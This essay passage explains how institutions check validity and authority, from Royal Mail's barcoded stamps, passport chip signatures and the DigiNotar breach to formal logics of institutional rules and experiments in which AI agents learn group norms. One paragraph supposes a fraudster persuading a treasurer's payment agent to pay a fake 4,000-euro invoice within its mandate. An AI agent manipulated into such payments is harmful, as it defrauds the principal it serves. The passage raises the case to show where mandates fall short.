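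Other cases are harder to judge. GB News' *Royal Mail brands stamp 'counterfeit'* describes a woman whose stamp Royal Mail ruled counterfeit, although letters with two others from the same book had arrived. Royal Mail seems to have made a mistake, but the whole book could have been counterfeit. The company gave that explanation in a similar case, saying that staff sorting a letter by hand had missed a good fake. Complaints to the Post Office about counterfeit stamps from its branches rose from 4 in 2018 to 70 between January 2023 and March 2024. The complaints don't show how many of the stamps were genuine, and many customers couldn't remember where they had bought theirs.

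A register can be wrong even when the scanner reads the barcode correctly. If a forger copied the barcode of an unsold stamp and posted the copy first, the register would presumably show the code as used, and the genuine stamp would later fail the check. Royal Mail also had an awkward number of roles, since it issued the stamps, ran the register, examined suspect stamps, collected the surcharge and heard the complaints.

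In late April 2024, Royal Mail temporarily stopped collecting the surcharge from recipients and promised an independent expert, according to IPC's *Royal Mail announces additional action to protect customers* (2024). That July, Royal Mail's *Stamping out counterfeits* (2024) named the stamp dealer Stanley Gibbons as the arbitrator. Customers must exhaust Royal Mail's complaints procedure before an expert from Stanley Gibbons examines the physical stamp and makes a binding decision.

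When someone appeals a barcode check, an expert examines the stamp's paper and ink. This is sensible because the expert uses different evidence and is less likely to repeat the scanner's mistake. Without an appeal, Royal Mail would have had little chance of discovering its false rejections, since its records would have listed Prest's stamp as counterfeit.

The US Postal Service had trouble acting on its own records. *USPS Loses $3.1B To Counterfeit Labels As Crackdown Flags Legitimate Packages* (Morton, 2026) describes an audit by the service's inspector general. According to the service's tracking data, 97 percent of packages with counterfeit labels still went through for delivery between October 2023 and February 2026. Employees at 20 processing sites had scanners that could detect counterfeit labels, but didn't always know about this function or use it.

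The service also diverted about 2 million packages whose senders had paid, or roughly 1 in 4,000 at its 2025 volume. According to an internal analysis of such errors in April 2026, 52 percent happened because customers posted their packages before sending the payment records, so the register didn't yet show the valid postage.

### How a border officer checks a passport chip

Digital signatures let an issuer put evidence of its approval on the object itself, so the checker doesn't need to look up every object. The issuer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Creating a signature requires the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.

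RSA, a widely used method, relies on remainders. In a toy version, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the issuer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. A checker raises the signature to the 3rd power and does the same:

> signing: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16
>
> checking: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4

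The result matches the message, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message to 5, the result wouldn't match. A forger could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are much harder to factor.

Most countries now issue passports with a chip that holds the traveller's details and photograph. A full check has these steps:

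1. The reader computes a digest of each part of the data, a short number that would change if anyone altered even one letter.
2. It compares these digests with a list of digests on the chip, and tests the passport office's signature on that list.
3. It tests the certificate for the key that made the signature. A certificate is a signed statement about whose key it is, and here the signature comes from the country's root key.
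4. It searches the country's revocation list, which names the certificates that the country has withdrawn.
5. If the chip supports it, the reader sends a random challenge that the chip can answer only with a private key of its own. A copied chip would have the same signed data but not this key.
6. The officer or a camera compares the traveller with the photograph.

The signature is evidence that the passport office issued the data, and the certificate is evidence that the country authorized the signing key. The revocation list covers keys but not individual passports, so to learn whether someone has reported this passport stolen, the officer has to search another register, such as Interpol's database of lost and stolen documents.

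Revoking a stolen key also casts doubt on the genuine documents signed with it. A passport office may sign with the same key for up to three months, so revoking that key would affect every genuine passport from that period. The Bank of Portugal had a similar problem when it called in all its 500-escudo notes.

The system fails if a reader skips a step. In 2008 security researchers made a passport chip in the name of Elvis Presley, signed it with their own key, and got a self-service machine at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport to accept it. The machine evidently hadn't checked whether any country vouched for the key. In 2018 two US senators complained that American border officers could read the data on passport chips but lacked the software to verify the signatures.

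### The DigiNotar certificates

A machine can perform every check and still accept something that should never have been issued. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, which browsers use to confirm that a site such as google.com is genuine. In July 2011 an intruder used the company's systems to create at least 531 certificates that no website owner had asked for, including one that covered Google's sites. The signatures were mathematically valid because they were made with DigiNotar's own keys. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

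DigiNotar noticed the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. An Iranian user exposed the fraud in late August after Google's Chrome browser warned him that the key in the certificate wasn't on its built-in list of Google's keys. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, so its honest customers' certificates stopped working too, and the company went bankrupt in September.

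DigiNotar also ran a service that browsers could use to check a certificate's status. It returned "good" for any serial number that wasn't on the revoked list, even one that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. The company couldn't list every false certificate because the intruder had tampered with the logs, so on 1 September it began returning "good" only for certificates in its records. Royal Mail's public stamp scanner works more like DigiNotar's original system, since it shows customers whether a barcode belongs to a known counterfeit. A stamp that passes could still be an unrecognised fake, which may be why Royal Mail advises people who bought from less reputable sellers to scan their stamps each time before use.

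Since 2018, Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in public logs. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. This makes it much harder to issue a certificate wrongly in secret, though it doesn't prevent wrongful issuance.

### Digital credentials and AI agents in 2026

A verifiable credential extends the passport chip's method to other documents. A university signs a file recording that someone has a degree, and the graduate keeps the file on a phone. An employer's software checks the signature and looks for the university on a list of recognised issuers. It can also download a string of bits from the university and look up the position assigned to that credential, where a 1 means the credential has been revoked. The usual standard requires the string to have at least 131,072 positions, so the university can't tell which graduate the employer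 is checking.

The European Union required every member state to offer residents a digital wallet for such credentials by 24 December 2026. Only three countries had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official responsible for digital transformation, said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working out how to certify the wallets, which may explain why he didn't seem to count the three early ones. In the United States, airport security officers already accept digital driving licences from some states.

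An AI agent acts for someone else, so its authority to do so must also be checked. A company treasurer who wants an agent to pay suppliers could sign a mandate that identifies the agent by its public key, limits each payment to 5,000 euros and expires at the end of the year. The agent would sign each payment order with its own key. The bank would check both signatures, the limit and the date. It would also check whether the treasurer had withdrawn the mandate and whether the company had given her the power to grant it. A similar signed and dated record could have shown whether Biden decided on each pardon before his aides ran the autopen.

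Official work on such proofs was still at an early stage in 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets many technical standards that American agencies follow, published a series of articles on the subject. In that series, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) explains why AI agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) explains how to design one. Companies had begun selling tools without waiting for a common standard. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports on a platform that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while the agent runs, with optional monitoring in hardware.

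A mandate limits what an agent may do but doesn't ensure that it judges well. If a fraudster persuades the treasurer's agent to pay a fake invoice for 4,000 euros, every signature will be correct and the payment will be within the limit. To catch the fraud, the agent would have to check the invoice with the supplier, which it can do only if its designers gave it a way to.

### When the entry is the money

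Some kinds of money exist only as records. A bitcoin is an entry in a ledger copied across thousands of computers. To spend it, the owner signs a transaction that transfers the entry to somebody else's key. The computers check that the signature is valid and that nobody has already spent the entry. The network accepts only one payment from each entry, so copying the file does not let the owner spend the same bitcoin twice.

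This removes the gap between an object and its record, but the ledger can still be wrong about who has the authority to spend. If a thief steals an owner's private key and spends the coins, the network treats the payment as valid, although a court may well decide that the coins still belong to the victim.

The rules of the ledger can also fail. On 15 August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create more than 184 billion bitcoins in one transaction, although the system's design allows for only 21 million. The software accepted the transaction, but developers released a corrected version within hours. Whether the new coins were valid then depended on which version people agreed to run. Enough people adopted the corrected one, and the network abandoned the part of the ledger that contained the coins.

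Quantum money is the limiting case of a mark that nobody can copy. The physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed it around 1970. Each note would have a serial number and a row of trapped photons, each polarised in one of four directions, and the bank would keep a secret list of the directions. Knowing them, the bank could measure each photon without disturbing it. A forger wouldn't know how to measure the photons, and a wrong measurement would destroy the information he needed. Quantum mechanics rules out any device that perfectly copies an unknown state. With n photons, a forger's best chance of turning one note into two that both pass is

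> (3/4)ⁿ

A counterfeit copy of a quantum banknote containing 100 photons has about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of passing the bank's check. Nobody carries such notes, because storing photons for long is still very difficult. Even if people did, a swindler could use a forged letter from the bank's governor to persuade the printer to make new ones, and the laws of physics would do little to prevent this.

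### Who authorised the authoriser?

Diploma mills sell degrees for little or no study, and their certificates pass any check that only confirms who issued them. In 2004 investigators in Pennsylvania applied to Trinity Southern University in Texas for a 299-dollar bachelor's degree on behalf of a cat called Colby Nolan. They listed a paper round and babysitting as his work experience. The university offered him an executive MBA for another 100 dollars, and he received it. The university could truthfully have told an employer that Nolan was a graduate.

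In the formula, *Issued* is true and *Authority* is false. To find this out, the employer has to check who licensed or accredited the university. But Axact, a Pakistani diploma mill company that *The New York Times* exposed in 2015, ran websites for hundreds of invented schools and for invented accreditation bodies that vouched for them. An employer would then need to check who recognised the accreditor, and so on.

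In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained where such a chain stops. An Oxfordshire by-law is valid if the county council made it using powers granted by a minister's order. The order is valid if the minister made it using powers granted by a statute, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. No further law makes the enactments of the Queen in Parliament law. Courts and officials use the rule that these enactments are law, which Hart called the rule of recognition. Whether people accept this rule is a question of fact, but Hart thought it made no sense to call the rule itself valid or invalid, just as nobody could check whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long.

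Critics say Hart's account is circular, because the ultimate rule depends on what officials accept, but the law determines who is an official. People can treat someone as an official before any law makes them one, as Chileans did with Pinochet, which may partly answer this objection. The account's implications are also less clear when officials disagree.

The chain of digital signatures that software checks ends at a country's root key. No higher key signs it, so each border authority has to decide which root keys to trust. Spain doesn't recognise Kosovo as a state and began accepting its passports only in January 2024, several years after some of its neighbours. The passports' chips hadn't changed, so a machine with an outdated list of trusted keys would have gone on rejecting them. Whoever maintains the list has to keep it in line with what governments accept.

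Stanley Gibbons, the arbitrator for British stamps, is like the scorer in an ordinary game, who applies a rule and has the final word but can still be wrong. Hart distinguished this from a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says. If Stanley Gibbons wrongly rules that a stamp is counterfeit, the surcharge stands, even though the stamp came from Royal Mail. A billing system should follow that ruling, but it would be a wrong label for training a counterfeit detector.

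## Writing an institution's rules as formal logic

A billing system that has to follow Stanley Gibbons's rulings needs the rule that makes them binding, and it can't learn that rule from photographs of stamps. Since the 1990s, logicians and computer scientists have tried to write such rules in a notation that a program can reason with. Most of them started from Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C".

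### Powers and permissions

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot (1996), in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*, turned the formula into a logical connective:

> A ⇒ₛ B

This means that A counts as B within institution s. They combined it with an operator for action, in which EᵢA means that agent i brings it about that A. The formula

> EᵢA ⇒ₛ EᵢB

then gives i a power, because by doing A, i also does B as far as the institution is concerned. If A is a signed register and B is a couple's marriage, the registrar can marry two people by signing. A passer-by can produce the same ink marks, but no rule gives them that effect.

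An ordinary "if … then" would be too rigid for an institution's rules, because they can have exceptions. In classical logic, if A guarantees B, then A together with anything else still guarantees B. Governatori and Rotolo's *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency* gives the example of an auction, where raising a hand may count as a bid, but not if the person also scratches his head. The paper uses defeasible logic, in which one rule can override another. A conclusion stands if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger applicable rule in its favour.

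Royal Mail's barcode rules fit this pattern. A general rule makes the company's stamps valid, a second overrides it to exclude stamps without a barcode, and a third overrides the second to readmit old Christmas stamps. A programmer can add Anscombe's abnormal circumstances as further exceptions without rewriting the general rule, but somebody has to think of each one.

Having the power to do something is different from having permission to do it. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, borrow the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the church. If he marries them without the promise, his superiors may punish him, but the marriage is valid. A priest may also have both power and permission but be too sick to hold the ceremony.

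In the working formula for validity, *authority* means power. The clerk who sold the upside-down Jennies had that power, although he presumably wasn't permitted to sell misprints. A checker that tested for permission instead of power would reject valid documents whenever an official had broken an office rule in issuing them.

Artikis and Sergot built the distinction into a program for NetBill, a system for selling digital goods online. In one version, a merchant has the power to send any customer a price quote but is permitted to send each customer only ten unsolicited ones. The merchant pays a fine for sending an eleventh, but the customer can still accept it and create a contract. In a stricter version, merchants have the power to quote only to customers who asked. They are still permitted to send a few unsolicited quotes without a fine, but accepting one doesn't create a contract.

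### Classification and constitution

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The Many Faces of Counts-As*, argue that "counts as" covers more than one relation. Suppose a legal system has a rule that conveyances for people or goods count as vehicles. Bicycles are such conveyances, so they count as vehicles in that system. The statement about conveyances is constitutive, because it is one of the rules that define the system. The statement about bicycles only classifies them. It follows from the rules, but nobody enacted it. If R is the set of rules that define a context, then, slightly simplified:

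> classification: "if A then B" is true in every situation that satisfies R
>
> constitution: "if A then B" is itself one of the rules in R

A program may conclude from a rule about conveyances that bicycles are vehicles, but not that the legal system contains a rule about bicycles. If parliament repeals the rule about conveyances, the conclusion loses its support. A program that had stored the conclusion as a separate rule would go on treating bicycles as vehicles.

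A pattern that a counterfeit detector learns, such as "paper with this portrait counts as money", is usually neither one of the central bank's rules nor a consequence of them.

*Revisiting Constitutive Rules* points out that some of these rules also involve change. "Bikes count as vehicles" works like a definition, but raising a hand at an auction creates a bid. Rules for stamps have to handle change too, since people sell, post and withdraw stamps at particular times.

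### The life of a stamp in six rules

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for this purpose, and the NetBill program uses it. The program keeps a list of events and of the facts that each event starts or ends. A fact holds now if an earlier event started it and no event since has ended it. A simplified set of rules for British stamps could look like this:

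1. If someone with the power to issue stamps sells stamp x, x becomes *issued*.
2. If anyone posts a letter bearing x, x becomes *used*.
3. If someone with the power to cancel stamps postmarks x, x becomes *cancelled*.
4. If someone with the power to withdraw stamps withdraws a kind of stamp, that kind becomes *withdrawn*.
5. A stamp is *valid* while it is issued and is not used, cancelled or of a withdrawn kind.
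6. A stamp pays for a letter if it is valid at the moment of posting and its value is at least the price of the letter.

In symbols, the first and fifth rules are:

> initiates(sell(a, x), Issued(x), t) ← Power(a, issue, t)
>
> Valid(x, t) ⇔ Issued(x, t) ∧ ¬Used(x, t) ∧ ¬Cancelled(x, t) ∧ ¬Withdrawn(kind(x), t)

The sixth rule needs the stamp's denomination. A 10p stamp is always worth 10 pence, but the value of a first-class stamp changes with the price of a first-class letter. American "Forever" stamps work the same way, according to USPS's *604 Postage Payment Methods and Refunds*.

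Now take stamp A, an ordinary first-class stamp without a barcode, and its later replacement, stamp B.

| Date | Event | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | The printer finishes A | A is not yet valid |
| June 2021 | A post office sells A for 85p | A is valid |
| 31 January 2023 | Royal Mail's withdrawal takes effect | A is void |
| September 2023 | The owner sends A in and gets B, which has a barcode | A is void, B is valid |
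| October 2023 | The owner posts a £1.25 letter with B | B has paid for the letter and is now void |
| The next day | A sorting machine postmarks B | B is still void |

The withdrawal made stamp A void while it lay in a drawer. If a hoaxer had announced the withdrawal, the program could have recorded the announcement, but the fourth rule would have given it no effect. Stamp B could pay for its letter because, in this version of the event calculus, a fact starts to hold just after the event that causes it. B therefore still counted as unused when the letter was posted, but counted as used by the time anyone could try it on a second letter.

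B was also void before it was marked. If the sorting machine had missed it, B would have looked new but been invalid. The American postal service sells precancelled stamps, which are already cancelled but which a mailer with a permit can still use, so an American version of the third rule would need an exception.

*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, distinguishes causing from counting as, and a postmark involves both. Anyone who presses an inked die on a stamp causes a mark, but whether the mark counts as a cancellation depends on that person's role.

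Writing the rules down also exposes an ambiguity in the six-month grace period that Royal Mail gave customers. A may have remained valid until the end of July, or it may have become void in January, with Royal Mail only postponing the surcharge. Customers would hardly have noticed the difference, but a programmer has to choose one reading, and the table follows the second.

### Rules that feed other rules

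One rule can depend on a status that another rule creates. For example, a vote in Parliament, with royal assent, counts as enacting the Postal Services Act 2000. The Act gives Royal Mail the power to issue a document that counts as a Scheme, which sets out its terms (Royal Mail, 2025). Under the Scheme, putting a valid stamp on a letter counts as paying for it, and Royal Mail undertakes to carry letters that are paid for and meet its other terms. The Y of each rule is part of the X of the next, so a program can trace a letter's status back to Parliament, whose Acts are valid law under Hart's rule of recognition.

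Rules can also govern changes to other rules. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, formalised such changes, for example when a government's vote counts as changing a rule. This is difficult because the change may alter the conditions that made it lawful. His framework can also check rules at one level against those at another, such as national regulations against a European directive or a human rights charter, and then look for the smallest set of additions, deletions and changes that would make the regulations comply.

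### Trees as goalposts

A robot also needs a link between words such as "buyer" and the people and things around it. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, call this link grounding. They describe an institution as a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms, without mentioning particular people or things. Children can ground the institution of football by treating two trees as the goalposts, a meadow as the pitch and a boy called Tom as the goalkeeper. Robots could use the same rules by taking the roles themselves and playing with a different ball.

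In a later paper, *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti used norms to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A norm for a shop might be that a buyer must pay. The system checks whether the agent's behaviour has fulfilled the norm, violated it or done neither, and rewards the agent accordingly. In proof-of-concept experiments, agents learned to follow such norms and could apply what they had learned in new settings without retraining.

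The children in the meadow can ground "goalpost" easily because any tree becomes a goalpost if they agree that it is one. A shop can't make a forged note money by agreement. The forger tries to get the shop's system to ground "banknote" in the wrong piece of paper. If he succeeds, every rule about banknotes will give the wrong result for that paper, even though the rules themselves contain no mistake.

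An agent also can't learn from grounding why a status is worth having. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, observe that in most such systems a status like "payment" is just a label. In their example, Bob's program has the goal "have a book". If it has been programmed to make a payment, it can get a book in a shop but not in a library, where nothing counts as payment. Cunha and colleagues propose attaching a purpose to each status, so that an agent can look for whatever status leads to having a book and then find out which action creates it. They illustrate the model with scenarios and leave its implementation for later. Knowing the purpose of payment wouldn't help the shop decide whether Bob's money was real.

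### What the rules still need

Formal rules handle revocation and authority better than a classifier can. Royal Mail could void millions of stamps by recording one event, without collecting new images. But the program can't observe events by itself. The rule against reusing stamps is clear, yet *Some examples of reused stamps are more blatant than others* reports that Linn's regularly found reused stamps on its own subscription mail that automated handling had let through. Most had been cut from old envelopes and glued or taped in place.

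Unrecorded events are dangerous because the event calculus usually treats whatever it can't prove as false. If nobody recorded that a stamp was used, the program treats the stamp as unused. DigiNotar's status service originally worked in a similar way, treating a certificate as not revoked if it had no record of a revocation.

Some rules also contain vague words. USPS rejects stamps that are "mutilated or defaced", and according to Linn's, it counts glue or tape as defacement. A programmer could add that, but would still have to decide whether a torn corner or a coffee stain counts. By contrast, USPS lets customers punch identifying holes in stamps if each hole is no more than 1/32 of an inch wide, which a machine can measure. Royal Mail requires packaging that "in our opinion" is unlikely to cause harm. A program can record that opinion once somebody has formed it, but can't derive it from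 the parcel.

A programmer can hide these difficulties by giving them a name. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise a model that lists which agents, such as professors, can exercise a power but doesn't explain what exercising it involves. They accept that programs have to simplify, but want designers to analyse the concept first so that they know what they are leaving out. The six stamp rules similarly treat "power" as a bare condition and leave out all the law about who may sell stamps for Royal Mail.

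Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. Any change in the wording of Royal Mail's Scheme makes a new Scheme, and the version of 28 July 2025 replaced one that was less than four months old. When Royal Mail announced its barcodes in February 2022, it planned to include Christmas stamps in the swap of old stamps, but it excluded them after hearing from customers. A program that still followed the original plan would have rejected valid Christmas stamps. If somebody noticed the change, correcting the program would take one new line, which is much easier than retraining a detector.

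### Language models as translators

Translating law into logic by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In an early study, *From Text to Structure* (Janatian, Westermann and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 turned legislation into structured pathways for legal advice software. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated 60 percent of the pathways as equal to or better than ones people had made.

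Work since 2025 has moved closer to the logics described above. In *From Legal Text to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models split an Australian telecommunications consumer protection code into small pieces and turn them into defeasible rules. The rules matched experts' versions well enough that the researchers called the method promising, particularly with careful prompting. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) divided the work on American tax problems between a language model and a logic program that does the calculation. The system performed much better when they translated the tax rules in advance and showed the model similar cases already written in logic.

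The highest figure, soundness above 99 percent, comes from a team at Amazon. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models, with optional help from people, to translate written policies into logic. To check a statement against a policy, the system can translate the statement several times and compare the translations. Its soundness score means that it almost never confirmed a statement that didn't follow from the policy. A very cautious system can score well on soundness while failing to confirm many correct statements. A bank might accept those failures when approving payments, but customers whose valid documents were not confirmed would complain.

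Small error rates also add up over a long text. If a model translated each rule correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six stamp rules right about 94 percent of the time, but all the rules in a 100-rule statute only about 37 percent of the time. Software can prove that a conclusion follows from the translated rules, but not that the translation matches what the legislature meant, because the legislature didn't write in logic.

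Even a perfect translation has no official status of its own. If Royal Mail's Scheme and a program based on it give different results for a stamp, the Scheme prevails, unless someone with the power to do so has adopted the program as the rule.

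## Learning from other people's reactions which authority counts

A program that contains Royal Mail's rules goes out of date each time the company changes them, until somebody edits it. A system could instead work out which institution the people around it treat as authoritative, then follow that institution's latest decisions. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) recommends this for AI in general in *Alignment is social*. Developers now often train a model on people's preferences or on written principles. Hadfield objects that a group's norms keep changing, so a model also has to observe what the group accepts now. Her example is the shifting expectations about mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic.

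### Two buyers and a dishonest seller

The proposal builds on an earlier model of how law can work without police. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) describe two buyers, A and B, who buy from the same seller in every period. The seller sometimes has a chance to cheat one of them and save the cost of a proper delivery. No court can force him to pay, so the buyers can punish him only by refusing to deal with him for one period.

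Let P be the price, c the cost of a proper delivery, and δ the value today of one euro earned next period. Cheating saves the seller c, and each sale he then loses costs him the profit P − c one period later. A boycott by one buyer fails, and a boycott by both succeeds, when

> δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c)

Suppose the price is 100 euros, a proper delivery costs the seller 55 and δ is 0.9. Cheating saves him 55 euros. Losing one sale costs him only 40.50 euros, so a boycott by the victim alone won't stop him. Losing two sales costs him 81 euros, which is more than he saves by cheating.

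B therefore has to punish the seller for cheating A, and the two buyers have to agree on what counts as cheating. This is difficult because each judges deliveries in a private way that the other can't predict. A third party can help if its judgments are public and known to everyone. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include village elders, a Dutch merchants' guild and the United States Supreme Court. The third party doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because the buyers do that themselves. Later work calls it a classification institution because it sorts actions by whether they deserve punishment.

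In the model, B joins the boycott, giving up a purchase for A's sake, to show that she still supports the arrangement. If she stayed out, A and the seller would conclude that boycotts no longer work, and she would lose her own protection too. This reason is enough only if she expects to benefit from future judgments, so the institution has to be general, stable, impersonal and open to arguments from people like her. Legal philosophers usually value these features because they make law fair or easy to follow, but here they also keep the volunteers willing to enforce it.

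People follow the institution because they expect others to, as in the theory of institutions as rules in equilibrium. Hadfield says this common knowledge is "the only thing that makes them authoritative". The idea resembles Hart's rule of recognition, except that Hart focused mainly on officials and Hadfield includes everyone who might punish a wrongdoer.

Hadfield uses the term normative competence for the general ability to enter an unfamiliar group, work out what it permits and predict how that will change. She thinks humans have this ability, and that a person dropped into any community could learn its norms by watching. The newcomer would have to notice sanctions, which range from criticism to exclusion, and work out what provoked them. The newcomer would also have to find out which of several rival institutions the group has chosen, though Hadfield and Weingast leave open how groups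 make that choice.

### A red sign in a berry field

Researchers have tried out parts of the proposal in small artificial worlds. In the 2024 experiment *Altared Environments*, 16 agents trained by reinforcement learning lived in a field of berries. Half preferred red berries and half preferred green, but all of them could plant red, green or a third colour. Berries ripened faster the more one colour dominated, so the group did best if everyone planted the same colour. But planting earned no reward, so agents had an incentive to eat what others had planted.

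Each agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted, and after eating it might turn grey until it planted again. The others could therefore see who was planting what, and could "zap" anyone they chose. In the two conditions that had a rule, the rule was to plant red, and the rewards were:

| Event | Reward to the agent |
|---|---|
| Eating a ripe berry | +1, or +2 for its preferred colour |
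| Planting a berry | 0 |
| Getting zapped | −10 |
| Zapping an agent that isn't red | +10 |
| Zapping a red agent | −10 |

In one of these conditions the rule was hidden, so agents could discover it only through the rewards. The other added an "altar", a sign in the middle of the map that displayed a picture of red berries. When an agent stepped on the altar, the picture went into a memory slot that became part of the agent's observations. A third condition had no rule, and zapping did not change the reward of the agent that did it.

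The agents with the altar collected the most reward from berries, after subtracting the penalties for getting zapped. Red berries made up more than 95 percent of the field both with the altar and with the hidden rule, while the agents without a rule never settled on a colour. The two groups with a rule differed mainly in enforcement. Agents with the altar zapped rule-breakers more and more often as training went on, while those with the hidden rule largely stopped, and more of them went unpunished for not planting.

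But the altar always showed red. The memory slot could therefore reveal whether an agent had visited the middle of the map, but not which colour the group approved, because that colour never varied. In the terms of information theory, the information that a sign's colour S carries about the rule R can't exceed the variation in S, which was zero:

> I(S; R) ≤ H(S) = 0

An agent that had learned "zap anyone who isn't red" would have behaved exactly like one that had learned "zap anyone whose colour differs from the altar's". The rupee notes of October 2016 were ambiguous in the same way. The altar may have helped for some other reason, such as giving the network an extra input. The result could also be chance, since the paper doesn't give the number of training runs. The paper acknowledges that the altar's information was fixed and suggests changing it in future work. An easy check would be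 to show the trained agents a green altar and see whom they zap.

The designers also rewarded the agents for zapping the right targets. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the buyers have to find punishment worthwhile on their own, and their shared expectations give the institution its authority. An agent would have benefited from the altar even if no other agent had ever looked at it.

### The chieftains of Skymeadow

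A newcomer may also face several would-be authorities. In *Normative Modules* (2024), Sarkar, Blair and colleagues put an agent running on GPT-4 into an imaginary village called Skymeadow, where people harvest fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The agent is told to be a good citizen, but not whom to obey.

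Some newcomers had an extra component, the normative module. Before a newcomer acts, the module uses the language model to predict whether the community would criticise a possible action, and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the community's, using the weighted majority algorithm. In a typical version, every chieftain starts with a weight of 1, and each mismatch with the community halves it. If one of three chieftains matches the community for three rounds and the other two never do, the weights become 1, ⅛ and ⅛, so the first chieftain holds 80 percent of the total.

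In the first experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain. The newcomer with the module still sometimes obeyed her when the village had only one other resident, but almost completely stopped when there were five others. A newcomer without the module went on obeying her much of the time, even while the villagers criticised it. In the second experiment, there were several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the same one. The newcomer with the module picked the fruit she asked for at least 90 percent of the time in every version, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit. Sarkar and colleagues ran each version three times.

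This is closer to the problem of the invented accreditors that vouched for Axact's diploma mills, because an institution that sounds official may have no standing with anyone. But in Sarkar and colleagues' results, the chieftain whom the villagers follow asks for apples, and they pick apples. A newcomer could do well by copying its neighbours and ignoring her. It would show that it had learned to follow her only if she switched to plums and it switched too, before seeing anyone else do so. That is also when following an institution is more useful than copying a crowd.

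### Fifty arbitrary norms

A larger test, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), places a newcomer on a grid representing a café, alongside several scripted agents who mostly obey a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't remember them from training. One forbids leaving by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and others require a zigzag queue or assign seats by shirt colour. Breaking a norm is always physically possible, but a red X then appears on the offender for one turn.

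The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm while running errands, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. It recorded its current guess after every move. It then applied its last guess in new situations, both in the café and in other places such as a bank or a library. In each situation, the shortest route broke the norm. Li and colleagues counted a "joint success" only if the newcomer finished its errands without violating the norm.

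| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Small open models almost never succeeded. Newer models were already available when the study appeared and may do better. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was given the norm, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm rather than being unable to follow it.

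The human figure overstates how well the average person did, because Li and colleagues reported only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had an even chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed about 94 percent of the time. The test shows that people can solve these problems, as its designers intended, but not that the average person beats Claude Opus 5.

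The models were particularly poor at learning from others. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after somebody else did, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps it saw agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but it dropped the guess only when it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own experience.

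Letting each new machine learn mainly from its own punishments is expensive. If a hundred tills each had to accept a withdrawn banknote before learning to refuse it, the shops would lose a hundred notes, when one loss could have been enough if the tills shared what they learned.

Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which were variants of the same kinds of norm. The best method trained the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its joint success rate rose from zero to 13.7 percent, but it still barely revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more.

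Newcomers can also copy more than they need to. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), language models joined a group debate whose members answered "No response." to anyone who broke a hidden norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". Remembering earlier debates wasn't enough for the newcomers to learn the norm. Adding a module to infer norms helped, though results varied a lot between norms and models. When the members also had harmless habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied those too, even when they lost points for it. In Searle's terms, they treated conventions as rules, like a chess player who thinks the king has to be tall.

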